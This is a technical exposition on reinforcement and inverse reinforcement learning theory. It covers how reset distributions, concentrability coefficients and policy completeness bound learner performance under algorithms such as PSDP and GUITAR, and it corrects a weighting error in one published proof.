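Kakade and Langford introduced this argument for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Their learner can start from a "restart distribution" that the designer chooses. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeatedly mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one. It stops when no policy offers more than a small average advantage over the current one in the states the learner visits after a restart.

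Their setting has no fixed horizon. A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon. If the largest remaining average advantage is below $\epsilon$, then the learner's shortfall from an optimal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \max_s \frac{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}}(s)}{d^{\hat\pi}_{\rho}(s)} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_s \frac{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

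Here $d^{\hat\pi}_{\rho}$ describes the states the learner visits in episodes that start from $\rho$, including those it reaches after the restart. The second expression is larger but easier to use, because it depends only on the restart distribution.

The limit on the number of policy updates doesn't depend on the restart distribution, but the bound on the final policy's performance does. With badly chosen restarts, the algorithm can finish within that limit and still produce a poor policy. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy tends to visit to choose the restarts.

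A year later, Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, made that knowledge an input to PSDP. The user supplies a "base distribution" for each time step, which estimates how often a good policy visits each state. Their bound measures the mismatch by a distance instead of a ratio. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each step of PSDP solved to within $\epsilon$, the shortfall from a comparison policy $\pi$ in the class is at most

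$$H\epsilon + H\, d_{\mathrm{var}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s \left| \rho_h(s) - d_h^{\pi}(s) \right|$$

This distance stays finite when the resets miss some states, and it also works when the comparison policy's action is worse than the learner's in some states. The ratio argument requires a quantity that is never negative, so it compares the learner with the best action in every state. The policy class may not contain a policy that takes all of those actions, so the theory handles this with a separate condition called policy completeness.

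Bagnell and colleagues also tried improving the base distribution. In three small mazes, they ran PSDP with uniform weights, then again with weights taken from the policies it had learned. The number of steps to the goal, summed over all starting cells, fell from 55 to 48 in one maze and stayed the same in the other two.

*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a history of the field on Langford's website, describes both results as requiring "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Such an oracle is hard to obtain in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in imitation learning the demonstrations replace it whenever the expert is the comparison policy.

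### When a visited region is missing

If the resets leave out region 4, the coefficient is infinite, however well the learner does in the other three regions. The bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The learner may get lost in region 4 or walk straight through it, and we can't tell which from its errors at the reset states.

Learning can succeed even when the bound is vacuous, because coverage is sufficient but not necessary. In the 20-step tree, suppose the resets include every junction on the expert's route except the last. The coefficient is infinite because the expert passes through the last junction in every episode. But a learner that starts one junction earlier has only four sequences of two moves to try, so it will soon find the reward. Kakade and Langford's first ratio accounts for this because it includes the states that the learner reaches after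 a reset.

Offline learning is harder. The analyst has a fixed log of data and can't change how it was collected, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) concludes that an infinite coefficient makes consistent offline improvement impossible without further assumptions. A learner with resets can start in region 3 and walk on into region 4, but an offline learner has no way to find out what happens there.

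### Covering one policy or every policy

The derivation uses the ratio for one comparison policy. The proof by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also reaches this point, with an optimal policy as the comparison, and then replaces the ratio with a larger quantity that covers the whole policy class:

$$C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\rho; \Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{h}\, \max_s \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s)}{\rho_h(s)}$$

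The supremum is the largest value over all policies in the class. Much of the literature calls it simply the concentrability coefficient and calls the version for one policy *single-policy concentrability*.

Expert resets can be perfect for matching the expert and still fail to cover the policy class. In the four-region maze, they give a coefficient of 1 for the expert. The coefficient would be 7 for a policy in the class that spends 0.7 of its time in region 4, and infinite for one that enters a dead end the expert never entered.

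Covering every policy is useful when nobody knows which policy is best. Some proofs also need the resets to cover the states of the policy the learner ends up with, and a bound over the whole class guarantees this in advance. For matching a known expert, the derivation above requires only the expert's ratio.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) defines *coverability* as the smallest class-wide coefficient that any reset distribution could achieve. It can be computed by summing, at each step, the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches each state-action pair, and then taking the largest of these sums. In the 20-step tree, for each of the $2^{20}$ pairs at the last step, some policy reaches it with certainty. The coverability is therefore 1,048,576, so no reset distribution covers the whole class well, although covering the expert alone is easy.

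*Pushforward concentrability* is stricter. It compares the reset weight of each state with the probability of arriving there in one step, from any previous state and after any action:

$$C_{\mathrm{push}} = \max_h \sup_{s,a,s'} \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\rho_h(s')}$$

This measure doesn't depend on the policy class at all. It is never smaller than the class-wide coefficient, and it can be far larger.

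Work from 2026 uses both stricter and milder definitions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) establishes coverage in one way by finding a single reset distribution that covers the states reached by every sequence of policies, even if the policy changes at each step. That distribution must put some weight on every time step the learner can reach. If all episodes run to the end, the $H$ steps share a total weight of 1, so the coefficient is at least $H$.

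*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) concerns a different task, estimating how well a given policy would do from data that another policy collected. When the analysis groups states into regions, its coverage measure averages the squared ratio over the data instead of taking the largest ratio. Ignoring the choice of action, the formula for the four regions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[ \left( \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)} \right)^2 \right] = \sum_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)^2}{\rho(s)}$$

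The average ratio is 1.2 for uniform resets and about 2.2 for reversed ones, while the largest ratios are 1.6 and 4. A badly covered region affects the average less if the policy spends little time there, but the average is still infinite if the resets miss a region the policy visits.

### Theorem E.5: mixing expert and offline states

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues apply the change-of-distribution argument to inverse reinforcement learning. In their Theorem E.5, the learner resets to a pool of $N$ state-action pairs from the expert and $M$ offline pairs from some other policy, $\pi_B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

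$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \le H \min\left\{ \epsilon_{\Pi} + \epsilon_{\Pi}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}}{N}},\;\; C_B\left( \epsilon_{\Pi} + \epsilon_{\Pi}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}}{N+M}} \right) \right\} + H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathcal{R}}}{N}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

- The left side is the learner's shortfall from the expert under the true reward, where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies from all rounds.
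- $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ is the policy completeness error over the mixed reset states. It is the average improvement still available there that no policy in the class can make.
- $C_B$ is the largest ratio of $d^{\pi_E}(s)$ to $d^{\pi_B}(s)$, so it measures how well the offline data cover the expert.
- $C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}} = \ln(|\Pi||\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$ and $C_{\mathcal{R}} = \ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$ account for the number of policies and rewards under consideration.
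- $H\sqrt{C_{\mathcal{R}}/N}$ is the error from estimating the expert's behaviour with only $N$ pairs.
- $H\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{R}|/n}$ is the reward regret after $n$ updates of the discriminator.

The theorem assumes that PSDP solves every step exactly, so it leaves out optimization error. The only improvement then left at the reset states is what the policy class can't achieve, so $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ replaces $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[g(s)]$.

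The bound is the smaller of two terms, each from a different argument. The first argument uses only the expert's part of the pool. The second uses the whole pool and introduces the factor $C_B$. If the offline data miss a region that the expert visits, $C_B$ is infinite and only the first argument gives a useful bound. A learner that resets only to offline states has only the second argument, so a missing region makes its bound vacuous.

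For example, suppose $H = 100$, $N = 1{,}000$, $M = 9{,}000$, $C_B = 4$, $\epsilon_{\Pi} = 0.01$, $C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}} = 20$, $C_{\mathcal{R}} = 10$, $\ln|\mathcal{R}| = 7$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The minimum is 1.14 points, because its first argument is 1.14 and its second is 4.18. The estimation error adds 10 points and the reward regret adds 2.6, for a total of about 13.8 out of 100. Most of the bound comes from the limited number of demonstrations, and changing the resets would not change that part.

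### The missing weights in Equation 81

The first argument contains an error. The pool has $N$ expert pairs and $M$ offline pairs, all equally likely, so an average over the pool is a weighted average of its two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\mathrm{mix}}}[g] = \frac{N}{N+M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g] + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[g]$$

Equation 81 in the proof adds the two averages without these weights, although Espinosa-Dice and colleagues include them when they define the mixture in the main text. The proof then drops the offline average, which is never negative, and concludes that $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g] \le \epsilon_{\Pi}$. With the weights in place, the same step gives

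$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g] \le \frac{N+M}{N}\,\epsilon_{\Pi}$$

This is the $1/w$ rule from the four-region example, with $w = N/(N+M)$. A simple case shows that the factor is necessary. Suppose the remaining improvement averages 0.1 in the expert's states and 0 in the offline states. With 1,000 expert pairs and 9,000 offline pairs, the average over the pool is 0.01. The step as printed would limit the average over the expert's states to 0.01, but that average is 10 times larger.

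In the numerical example, the correction raises the first argument from 1.14 to 11.4 points. The second argument uses the correct weights, so it stays at 4.18 and becomes the minimum. The total rises from 13.8 to about 16.8.

The correction also changes how the bound depends on the amount of offline data. As printed, the first argument depends on $M$ only through $\epsilon_{\Pi}$, so a learner could add any amount of irrelevant data without increasing it. In the corrected version, adding offline data increases the factor because the expert's states make up a smaller share of the total. With 99,000 offline pairs instead of 9,000, the factor would be 100 instead of 10.

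A single coefficient can replace the two arguments. Offline data that cover the expert with coefficient $C_B$ give each state at least $1/C_B$ of the expert's weight, so the coefficient for the whole pool is at most

$$\frac{N+M}{N + M/C_B}$$

Each offline pair then counts as $1/C_B$ of an expert pair. This fits the term "exchange rate", which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use for $C_B$. In the example, the coefficient is 3.1, which is better than either 10 or 4.

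The proof has another gap, which affects the sampling terms in both arguments. It treats a limit on the average of $g$ as a limit on $g$ in every state. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 states allows a value of 10 in one of them, and $g$ can be as large as $H$. Using $H$ as the limit changes the first sampling term from $H\epsilon_{\Pi}\sqrt{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}/N}$ to $H^2\sqrt{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}/N}$. The new term still shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, but in the example it would be about 1,400 points, far more than the 100 available. A sharper statistical inequality could reduce it.

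Neither problem affects the basic coverage argument. The missing factor equals 1 when $M = 0$, and the sampling terms disappear with unlimited demonstrations. Expert states alone have a coefficient of 1 when the expert is the comparison policy, so offline states can't improve coverage in this theorem. They can improve it only when the learner's target is a policy other than the expert's.

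## Is covering the right states enough to guarantee efficient learning?

Covering the right states is not enough to guarantee efficient learning. Coverage ensures that the learner starts often enough in the states that matter, but the learner must also be able to work out from those starts which actions are good. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct problems in which the concentrability coefficient is only 6, yet the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the horizon. Guaranteeing efficient learning therefore requires a second condition, usually on the policy class.

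### A combination lock with good coverage

For every horizon $H$, the theorem gives a class of $2^H$ policies, a family of environments with two actions, and a reset distribution that covers the whole class with a coefficient of 6. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. In at least one of the environments, a learner needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to find a policy within 1/16 of the best in the class.

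The proof covers *proper deterministic* algorithms, which must return a policy from the given class (proper) and make no random choices of their own (deterministic). Strictly, the theorem leaves open whether a randomized algorithm, or one that returns a policy outside the class, could do better.

The environments resemble a combination lock whose code is a sequence of $H$ actions. At each step, the learner is in one of three hidden states. It is in the "good" state if it has followed the code so far and in the "bad" state if it has made a mistake. The third state, the "distractor", can't be reached from the true start, but resets can place the learner there. The learner sees only one of exponentially many observations at each step, so it almost never sees the same one twice.

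The policy class contains every fixed sequence of actions. After a reset, the average reward depends on the sequence and the hidden state:

| Actions after the reset | Good (1/4 of resets) | Distractor (1/4) | Bad (1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the code, last action reversed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any other sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

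Every sequence earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the learner gets no information about the code from these episodes. It has to guess the code from the true start, where there are $2^H$ possibilities.

The distractor states cause the difficulty. If the resets came only from demonstrations of the code, they would contain only good states. The correct last action would then earn 1 and the wrong one 0, and the learner could work backwards from there. The concentrability coefficient doesn't capture this problem because it measures only whether the resets include enough of the states a policy visits, not which other states they include.

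Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a policy class realizable only if it contains a policy that is optimal from every state. The class here contains the code, which earns the full reward from the true start, but it is not realizable because good and distractor states require opposite last actions, and no fixed sequence can end in both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore left the realizable case open in 2025. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) has since shown that learning can require exponentially many samples in that case too.

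A learner that can return to the same observation can avoid this problem. It tries both final actions there and sees which one earns the reward, which separates good states from distractors. For environments with a limited number of hidden states, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm, PLHR, that combines such returns with a reset distribution. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the horizon, the number of hidden states and the pushforward concentrability coefficient. A physics simulator provides this kind of access because it can restore a demonstrated state any number of times. But the ant's continuous joint angles and speeds don't fit the assumption of a limited number of hidden states.

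Being able to start from any state does not make up for lacking a good reset distribution. In a companion theorem, the learner has a generative model and can query any state. Some distribution covers the whole policy class with a coefficient of 2, but the learner is not given it. Proper deterministic algorithms again need exponentially many samples.

### How PSDP fails in two steps

PSDP, the backward-training algorithm, fails on a much smaller example, even though the policy class contains a policy that is optimal from every state. The version below reproduces the averages that Krishnamurthy and colleagues give, with their small reward difference set to 0.01. An episode has two steps. Real episodes start at the entrance and never reach the ledge.

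| Step | State | Reset weight | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance | 1/4 | go to A | go to B |
| 1 | Ledge | 3/4 | go to B | go to C |
| 2 | A | 1/2 | reward 0 | reward 0.01 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | reward 1 | reward 1.01 |
| 2 | C | 0 | reward 0 | reward 1.02 |

The class has two policies, "always 0" and "always 1", and PSDP may choose a different one for each step. "Always 1" is optimal from every state and earns 1.01 from the entrance. Coverage is good. The entrance has a ratio of 4, A and B have ratios of at most 2, and C needs no weight because no policy reaches it from the entrance.

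PSDP trains the second step first. Action 0 earns an average of 0.50 over the resets to A and B, and action 1 earns an average of 0.51. Reliably detecting this 0.01 difference takes on the order of 10,000 episodes, so PSDP may well choose action 0 if it has fewer episodes than that.

PSDP then trains the first step with that choice fixed. Action 0 earns nothing from the entrance and 1 from the ledge, for an average of 0.75. Action 1 earns 1 from the entrance and nothing from the ledge, for an average of 0.25. PSDP therefore chooses action 0, and the finished policy earns nothing from the entrance. A mistake worth 0.01 in the second step has reduced the total reward by 1.01.

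More episodes would fix this case, but no fixed number is enough for every version of the example, because the difference can be as small as we like.

In longer tasks, such errors can multiply from step to step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that, with enough episodes, PSDP succeeds with a realizable class if the resets meet a stricter condition, such as coming from a mixture of policies in the class, which rules out places like the ledge. Even then, their bound on the number of episodes grows like the concentrability coefficient raised to a multiple of $H$. They also construct an environment with only about $H^2$ states in which PSDP's final error is exponentially larger than its error at each step, assuming that each step returns the least favourable policy within its error tolerance. Other algorithms can solve that environment with polynomially many episodes, so the backward training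 is at fault. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration fails on the same examples.

### Policy completeness

After PSDP had chosen action 0 for the second step, the best first move was action 1 from the entrance and action 0 from the ledge. Neither policy in the class makes both moves. A class satisfies *policy completeness* if this never happens. For every policy $\pi$ in the class and every step, the class must contain a policy that takes the best action in every state, given that $\pi$ will choose all the later actions:

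$$\tilde\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Completeness is stronger than realizability because it requires the policy class to contain the best response to flawed later actions as well as to optimal ones. A table that can store any action for any state is complete, but a neural network of fixed size may not be, because changing its action in one state can change its actions in others.

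With both completeness and a finite concentrability coefficient, PSDP needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in the coefficient, the horizon and the number of actions. When completeness holds only approximately, the proof by Krishnamurthy and colleagues gives

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; C \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \text{training error at step } h + \text{completeness error at step } h \right)$$

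where the completeness error is the average improvement at the reset states that some action could make but no policy in the class can. In the two-step example, the best moves at step 1 would earn 1 on average and the class manages 0.75, so the completeness error is 0.25. The second step adds a training error of 0.01. With $C = 4$, the bound is $4 \times 0.26 = 1.04$, just above the actual loss of 1.01.

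Expert resets don't require completeness if they match the expert's state distribution exactly and the class contains the expert, as MMDP and NRMM assume. The total shortfall is then at most the sum of the training errors. In the example, an expert who always takes action 1 visits only the entrance and B. With resets to those two states, PSDP would go to B and lose at most 0.01.

This argument fails when the resets weight the expert's states differently from how often the expert visits them, as happens when they use only some of the demonstrations. The learner can then give up reward in an underweighted state to gain reward in an overweighted one. Completeness prevents this tradeoff because it ensures that a policy in the class can take the best action in both states.

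### Completeness when the reward is unknown

In inverse reinforcement learning, the discriminator changes the reward in every round, and a class that is complete for one reward may not be for the next. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore define the error for a given policy $\pi$ and reward $r$, averaged over the expert's states $\rho_E$:

$$\epsilon_{\Pi}^{\pi,r} = \min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\; \sum_{s} \rho_E(s) \left[\, \max_{a} A_r^{\pi}(s,a) - \sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_r^{\pi}(s,a) \,\right]$$

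Inside the brackets, the first term is the improvement from taking the best action in state $s$, and the second is the improvement that a policy $\pi'$ makes there. The minimum selects the policy in the class that comes closest to the best actions on average. The *reward-agnostic policy completeness error* is the worst case over policies and rewards:

$$\epsilon_{\Pi} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\; r\in\mathcal{R}} \epsilon_{\Pi}^{\pi,r}$$

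PSDP can choose a different policy at each step, so the maximum over $\pi$ has to include such combinations.

Suppose a robot's camera can't distinguish two junctions, X and Y, which the expert visits equally often. The expert turns left at X and right at Y, but the robot must behave the same way at both. Its current policy turns each way half of the time, with these advantages under the current reward:

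| Junction | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| X | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Y | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Taking the best action at each junction would gain $(0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3$ on average. The best the robot can do is turn left at both, which gains $(0.4 - 0.2)/2 = 0.1$. The completeness error is the difference, 0.2.

Now suppose the discriminator changes so that left also has an advantage of 0.2 at Y. Turning left at both junctions gains the full 0.3, so the error is zero even though the robot still can't copy the expert. The reward-agnostic error is at least 0.2, because it also accounts for the first reward.

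### The three terms of Theorem 4.3

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this error to bound the learner's shortfall when it resets to expert states and the expert may lie outside the class. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes unlimited demonstrations, so that the resets match the expert's distribution exactly:

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; \underbrace{H\epsilon_{\Pi}}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{H^2\epsilon}_{\text{policy optimization}} + \underbrace{H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}}_{\text{reward regret}}$$

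- The misspecification term comes from improvements that no policy in the class can make. More practice can't reduce it, but a richer policy class might.
- The policy optimization term comes from imperfect training. $\epsilon$ is the accuracy to which PSDP solves each step, and more interaction makes it smaller.
- The reward regret comes from the discriminator, as before, and shrinks as the number of rounds $n$ grows.

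The proof measures the gap between the learner and the best action in each of the expert's states. A better policy in the class could close part of this gap, and PSDP bounds that part. The rest is $\epsilon_{\Pi}$, which no policy in the class could close. Summing both parts over $H$ steps gives the first two terms.

The total grows linearly with the horizon if $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ stays constant and $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$. For example, take $\epsilon_{\Pi} = 0.05$, $\ln|\mathcal{R}| = 7$ and $n = 10{,}000$:

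| Horizon | $\epsilon$ | Misspecification | Optimization | Reward regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 10 | 20 | 5.3 | 35.3 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 25.3 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the bound only if PSDP also becomes twice as accurate.

A bound that grows linearly with $H$ can still be too loose to be useful, because rewards here are at most 1 per step and the learner can never lose more than $H$ in total reward. The first term is informative only if $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ is below 1, and $\epsilon$ has to be a small fraction of $1/H$, since $\epsilon = 1/H$ would already allow a loss of $H$. The theorem also doesn't require $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ to stay constant as $H$ increases. It can be as large as $H$, because an advantage can be, and if it grows in proportion to $H$, the bound becomes quadratic again.

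### Even a helpful expert may not be enough

Without some condition like completeness, a learner can need exponentially many queries even if it can question the expert about any state. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) give the learner a generative model and an *expert oracle*. For any state and action, the oracle returns $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$, the expected total reward if the expert takes over after that action.

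For any $C$ up to $2^H$, there is a class of $C$ policies and an expert outside it for which finding a policy within 1/4 of optimal takes on the order of $C$ queries to either the oracle or the generative model. Jia and colleagues state this informally and sketch the proof. Li repeats the sketch in a 2025 thesis and suggests that the methods used to prove another lower bound in the thesis would make it formal.

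The environment offers two ways to earn a total reward of 1:

1. During the first $H-2$ steps, the learner's actions trace a path down a binary tree and earn nothing.
2. One secret state at step $H-1$ pays 1 for the correct action, and the episode then earns nothing more.
3. Every other state at step $H-1$ leads to a random one of $2^H$ final states. Each final state pays 1 for one of its two actions, with no pattern that would let the learner predict which.

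The expert knows the right action in every state, so it can earn 1 by any path. The oracle therefore gives both actions a value of 1 throughout the first $H-2$ steps, which doesn't help the learner find the secret state. The learner must either search for that state among about $C$ candidates or learn the right actions for the final states one at a time.

The policy class consists of $C$ fixed sequences of actions, one of which reaches the secret state and earns 1. This sequence differs from the expert's policy but does equally well, and the learner still can't find it efficiently. This is consistent with Theorem 4.3. If the expert's paths lead to the random final states, a fixed last action is right only about half of the time there, so the theorem's misspecification term allows a loss of about 0.5, twice the 0.25 in the lower bound.

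Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that efficient inverse reinforcement learning needs some structural assumption when the expert is outside the policy class, since a fixed set of demonstrations gives the learner less information than the oracle would. The oracle is very useful if the class does contain the expert. Li shows that AggreVaTe, an algorithm that queries the oracle in the states the learner visits, needs on the order of $H^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert. For $2^{20}$ policies, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 14, whereas a search through the class would have to consider more than a million candidates.

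### Few demonstrations, too many comparisons

The number of demonstrations isn't always the obstacle to efficient learning. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm, Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning (STILE), that needs few demonstrations even when the expert is outside the policy class. STILE assumes that the environment's dynamics are fully known, so it can calculate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

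1. For each pair of policies, STILE finds the test function that best separates their two distributions over states and actions.
2. For each policy, it computes the average of every test function and compares it with the average in the demonstrations.
3. It chooses the policy whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ and $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs, the shortfall is at most

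$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\, 3\Delta_{\Pi} + \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right) \right], \qquad \Delta_{\Pi} = \min_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{s,a} \left| d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \right|$$

The first term depends on how closely any policy in the class can match the expert's distribution. The second falls as demonstrations are added and depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

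STILE requires too much computation to be practical. A class of $2^{20}$ policies has about 550 billion pairs of policies, and a neural network with only 100 weights, each limited to two values, can represent up to $2^{100}$ policies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present STILE to show that limited demonstrations alone don't rule out good imitation, and they don't propose running it on policy classes like deep networks.

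STILE also doesn't overcome the lower bound of Jia and colleagues. If the dynamics were known, they would be enough to identify the secret state, because it is the only one that doesn't lead to the random final states. STILE's guarantee is also weak when every policy in the class visits very different states from the expert. The distance in the first term of its bound ranges from 0 to 2, and above 1/3 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. In the tree, an expert that ignores the secret state can be at a distance well above 1/3 from every policy in the class, including the one that gets the same reward as the expert.

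### Mistakes the learner cannot undo

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues concede that policy completeness can't distinguish a cliff, where no policy can recover from a slip, from a place where recovery is easy. Suppose every policy in the class has a 0.1 chance of slipping off the expert's route at the first of 100 steps, and each step on the route earns 1 point. On the cliff, the learner earns nothing after a slip. In a second environment, a slip puts the learner on a side path that leads straight back to the route, but some policies in the class don't follow that path.

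The completeness error is 0.1 in both environments, because a slip can lose all 100 points, it happens a tenth of the time, and the first state makes up a hundredth of the expert's states. The misspecification term is therefore 10 points in both. On the cliff, that loss is unavoidable. On the side path, a learner that practised there could lose almost nothing, but the error is a maximum over the whole class, so it reflects the policies that stay lost after a slip. Resets to expert states don't give the learner that practice directly, because the expert never leaves the route.

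Research on imitation with a queryable expert often uses a different measure, *expert recoverability*, which is how well the expert could correct an arbitrary mistake by the learner. It applies to algorithms such as DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues find it hard to connect the two measures, because completeness is an average over the expert's states, while recoverability depends on the states the learner reaches. They also question whether recoverability is the right measure for a learner that can't do everything the expert does.

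## Where should resets go when the learner cannot do what the expert does?

When the learner cannot do what the expert does, resets should cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit, even if the expert never enters them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue for this rule, and in their simulations such resets outperformed resets to expert states in two mazes. But the starting states in those tests came from a policy that had already solved the learner's task, and few practitioners would have such a policy.

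### Expert states the learner can't use

Resetting a learner to one of the expert's states doesn't help if the learner can't reach that state on its own. For example, a robot that can't jump high enough to dunk gains nothing from starting in the air beside the rim.

A learner may also reach the expert's state but be unable to continue as the expert would. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole and fail to insert it because it lacks a person's sense of touch. Another robot may match the expert's speed but be unable to steer around obstacles that fast. Backward training can expose this problem, because the learner's own policy for the later steps finishes each practice run and the run scores badly. But resets to the expert's states never place the second robot on a slower approach, so it gets little practice at one.

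Practice in unreachable states costs time, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues warn that it can also make the learner worse in states it does reach. Suppose a robot has to use the same step length everywhere. The expert jumps onto a ledge, while the robot can't jump and has to use a ramp. The rewards are:

| State | Who can reach it | Short steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Expert only | 1 | 0 |
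| Ramp | Learner | 0 | 0.6 |

With resets to the ledge, the robot learns to take short steps, which earn nothing in a real attempt. It learns to take long steps and earns 0.6 if the resets go to the ramp instead. An equal mixture also fails, because short steps then average 0.5 and long steps average 0.3. The robot therefore learns short steps, whose reward it can never collect in a real attempt, and loses the 0.6 it could have earned on the ramp.

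### The best realizable policy

The natural target for a misspecified learner is the *best realizable policy*, the one in its class with the smallest worst-case gap $G$ to the expert:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; G(\pi, r)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ solves the game between reward and policy. The learner can reach every state that $\pi^*$ visits and continue from there as $\pi^*$ does, because $\pi^*$ is one of the learner's own policies.

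In an earlier version of their work, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues defined $\pi^*$ as the policy in the class with the highest true reward. The two definitions can pick different policies. Suppose policy A falls short of the expert by 0.1 under one candidate reward and 0.8 under a second, while policy B falls short by 0.3 under both. If the first reward is the true one, A is better. But the learner isn't given the true reward, and B has the smaller worst-case gap.

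To see why the states of $\pi^*$ matter, split the learner's shortfall in two:

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\hat\pi, r) = \underbrace{J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi^*, r)}_{\text{expert versus best realizable}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*, r) - J(\hat\pi, r)}_{\text{best realizable versus learner}}$$

The resets have no influence on the gap between the expert and $\pi^*$. They do affect the gap between $\pi^*$ and the learner, which the performance difference lemma turns into a sum of advantages over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The coefficient that matters is therefore

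$$C^* = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

and the expert's state distribution does not appear in it. In their conference slides, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the reset distribution as specifying which policies the learner "competes" against.

The earlier version also includes a bound for the ideal case, in which the resets match the states of $\pi^*$ exactly, demonstrations are unlimited and reward learning is perfect:

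$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi^*, r) + H^2\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is again the accuracy to which PSDP solves each step. The policy completeness error disappears because $\pi^*$ belongs to the class, so at each step PSDP chooses a policy that does about as well as $\pi^*$ on average over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. In the ramp example, resets to the ramp alone lead PSDP to the best realizable policy.

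With an equal mixture of ledge and ramp, completeness matters again. The mixture covers $\pi^*$ with a coefficient of 2, and the completeness error is 0.3 because the robot can't both take short steps on the ledge and take long steps on the ramp. Their product gives a bound of 0.6, and the robot loses exactly that much. Adding the right states to the resets may therefore not be enough if useless ones remain.

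### GUITAR: offline data for practice, expert data for the reward

We can't assume the learner knows which states $\pi^*$ visits, because knowing them would solve most of its problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose approximating those states with *offline data*, recordings from some other policy $\pi_B$ that the learner can carry out. That policy doesn't have to be as good as the expert. They suggest that a large amount of such data may work better than recordings of an expert the learner can't imitate.

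Their algorithm, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), starts with $N$ state-action pairs from the expert and $M$ pairs from $\pi_B$. In each round, it does the following:

1. It adjusts the reward to widen the expert's lead over the learner, comparing the expert's pairs with the learner's own episodes from the true start. The update is online mirror descent, a no-regret method that keeps each new reward close to the previous one.
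2. It trains the policy on the new reward with PSDP, starting practice runs from the pooled expert and offline states.

After the last round, GUITAR returns the policy with the lowest validation error.

The method uses the offline data only in the second step. If the discriminator also treated them as examples of good behaviour, it would learn to reward the weaker policy's mistakes. Earlier methods that learn a reward from imperfect data avoid this by making strong assumptions about the data's structure. Using the data for resets requires much weaker assumptions. For example, a recording of a robot beside a half-open drawer can provide a useful starting point even if the robot opened the drawer badly.

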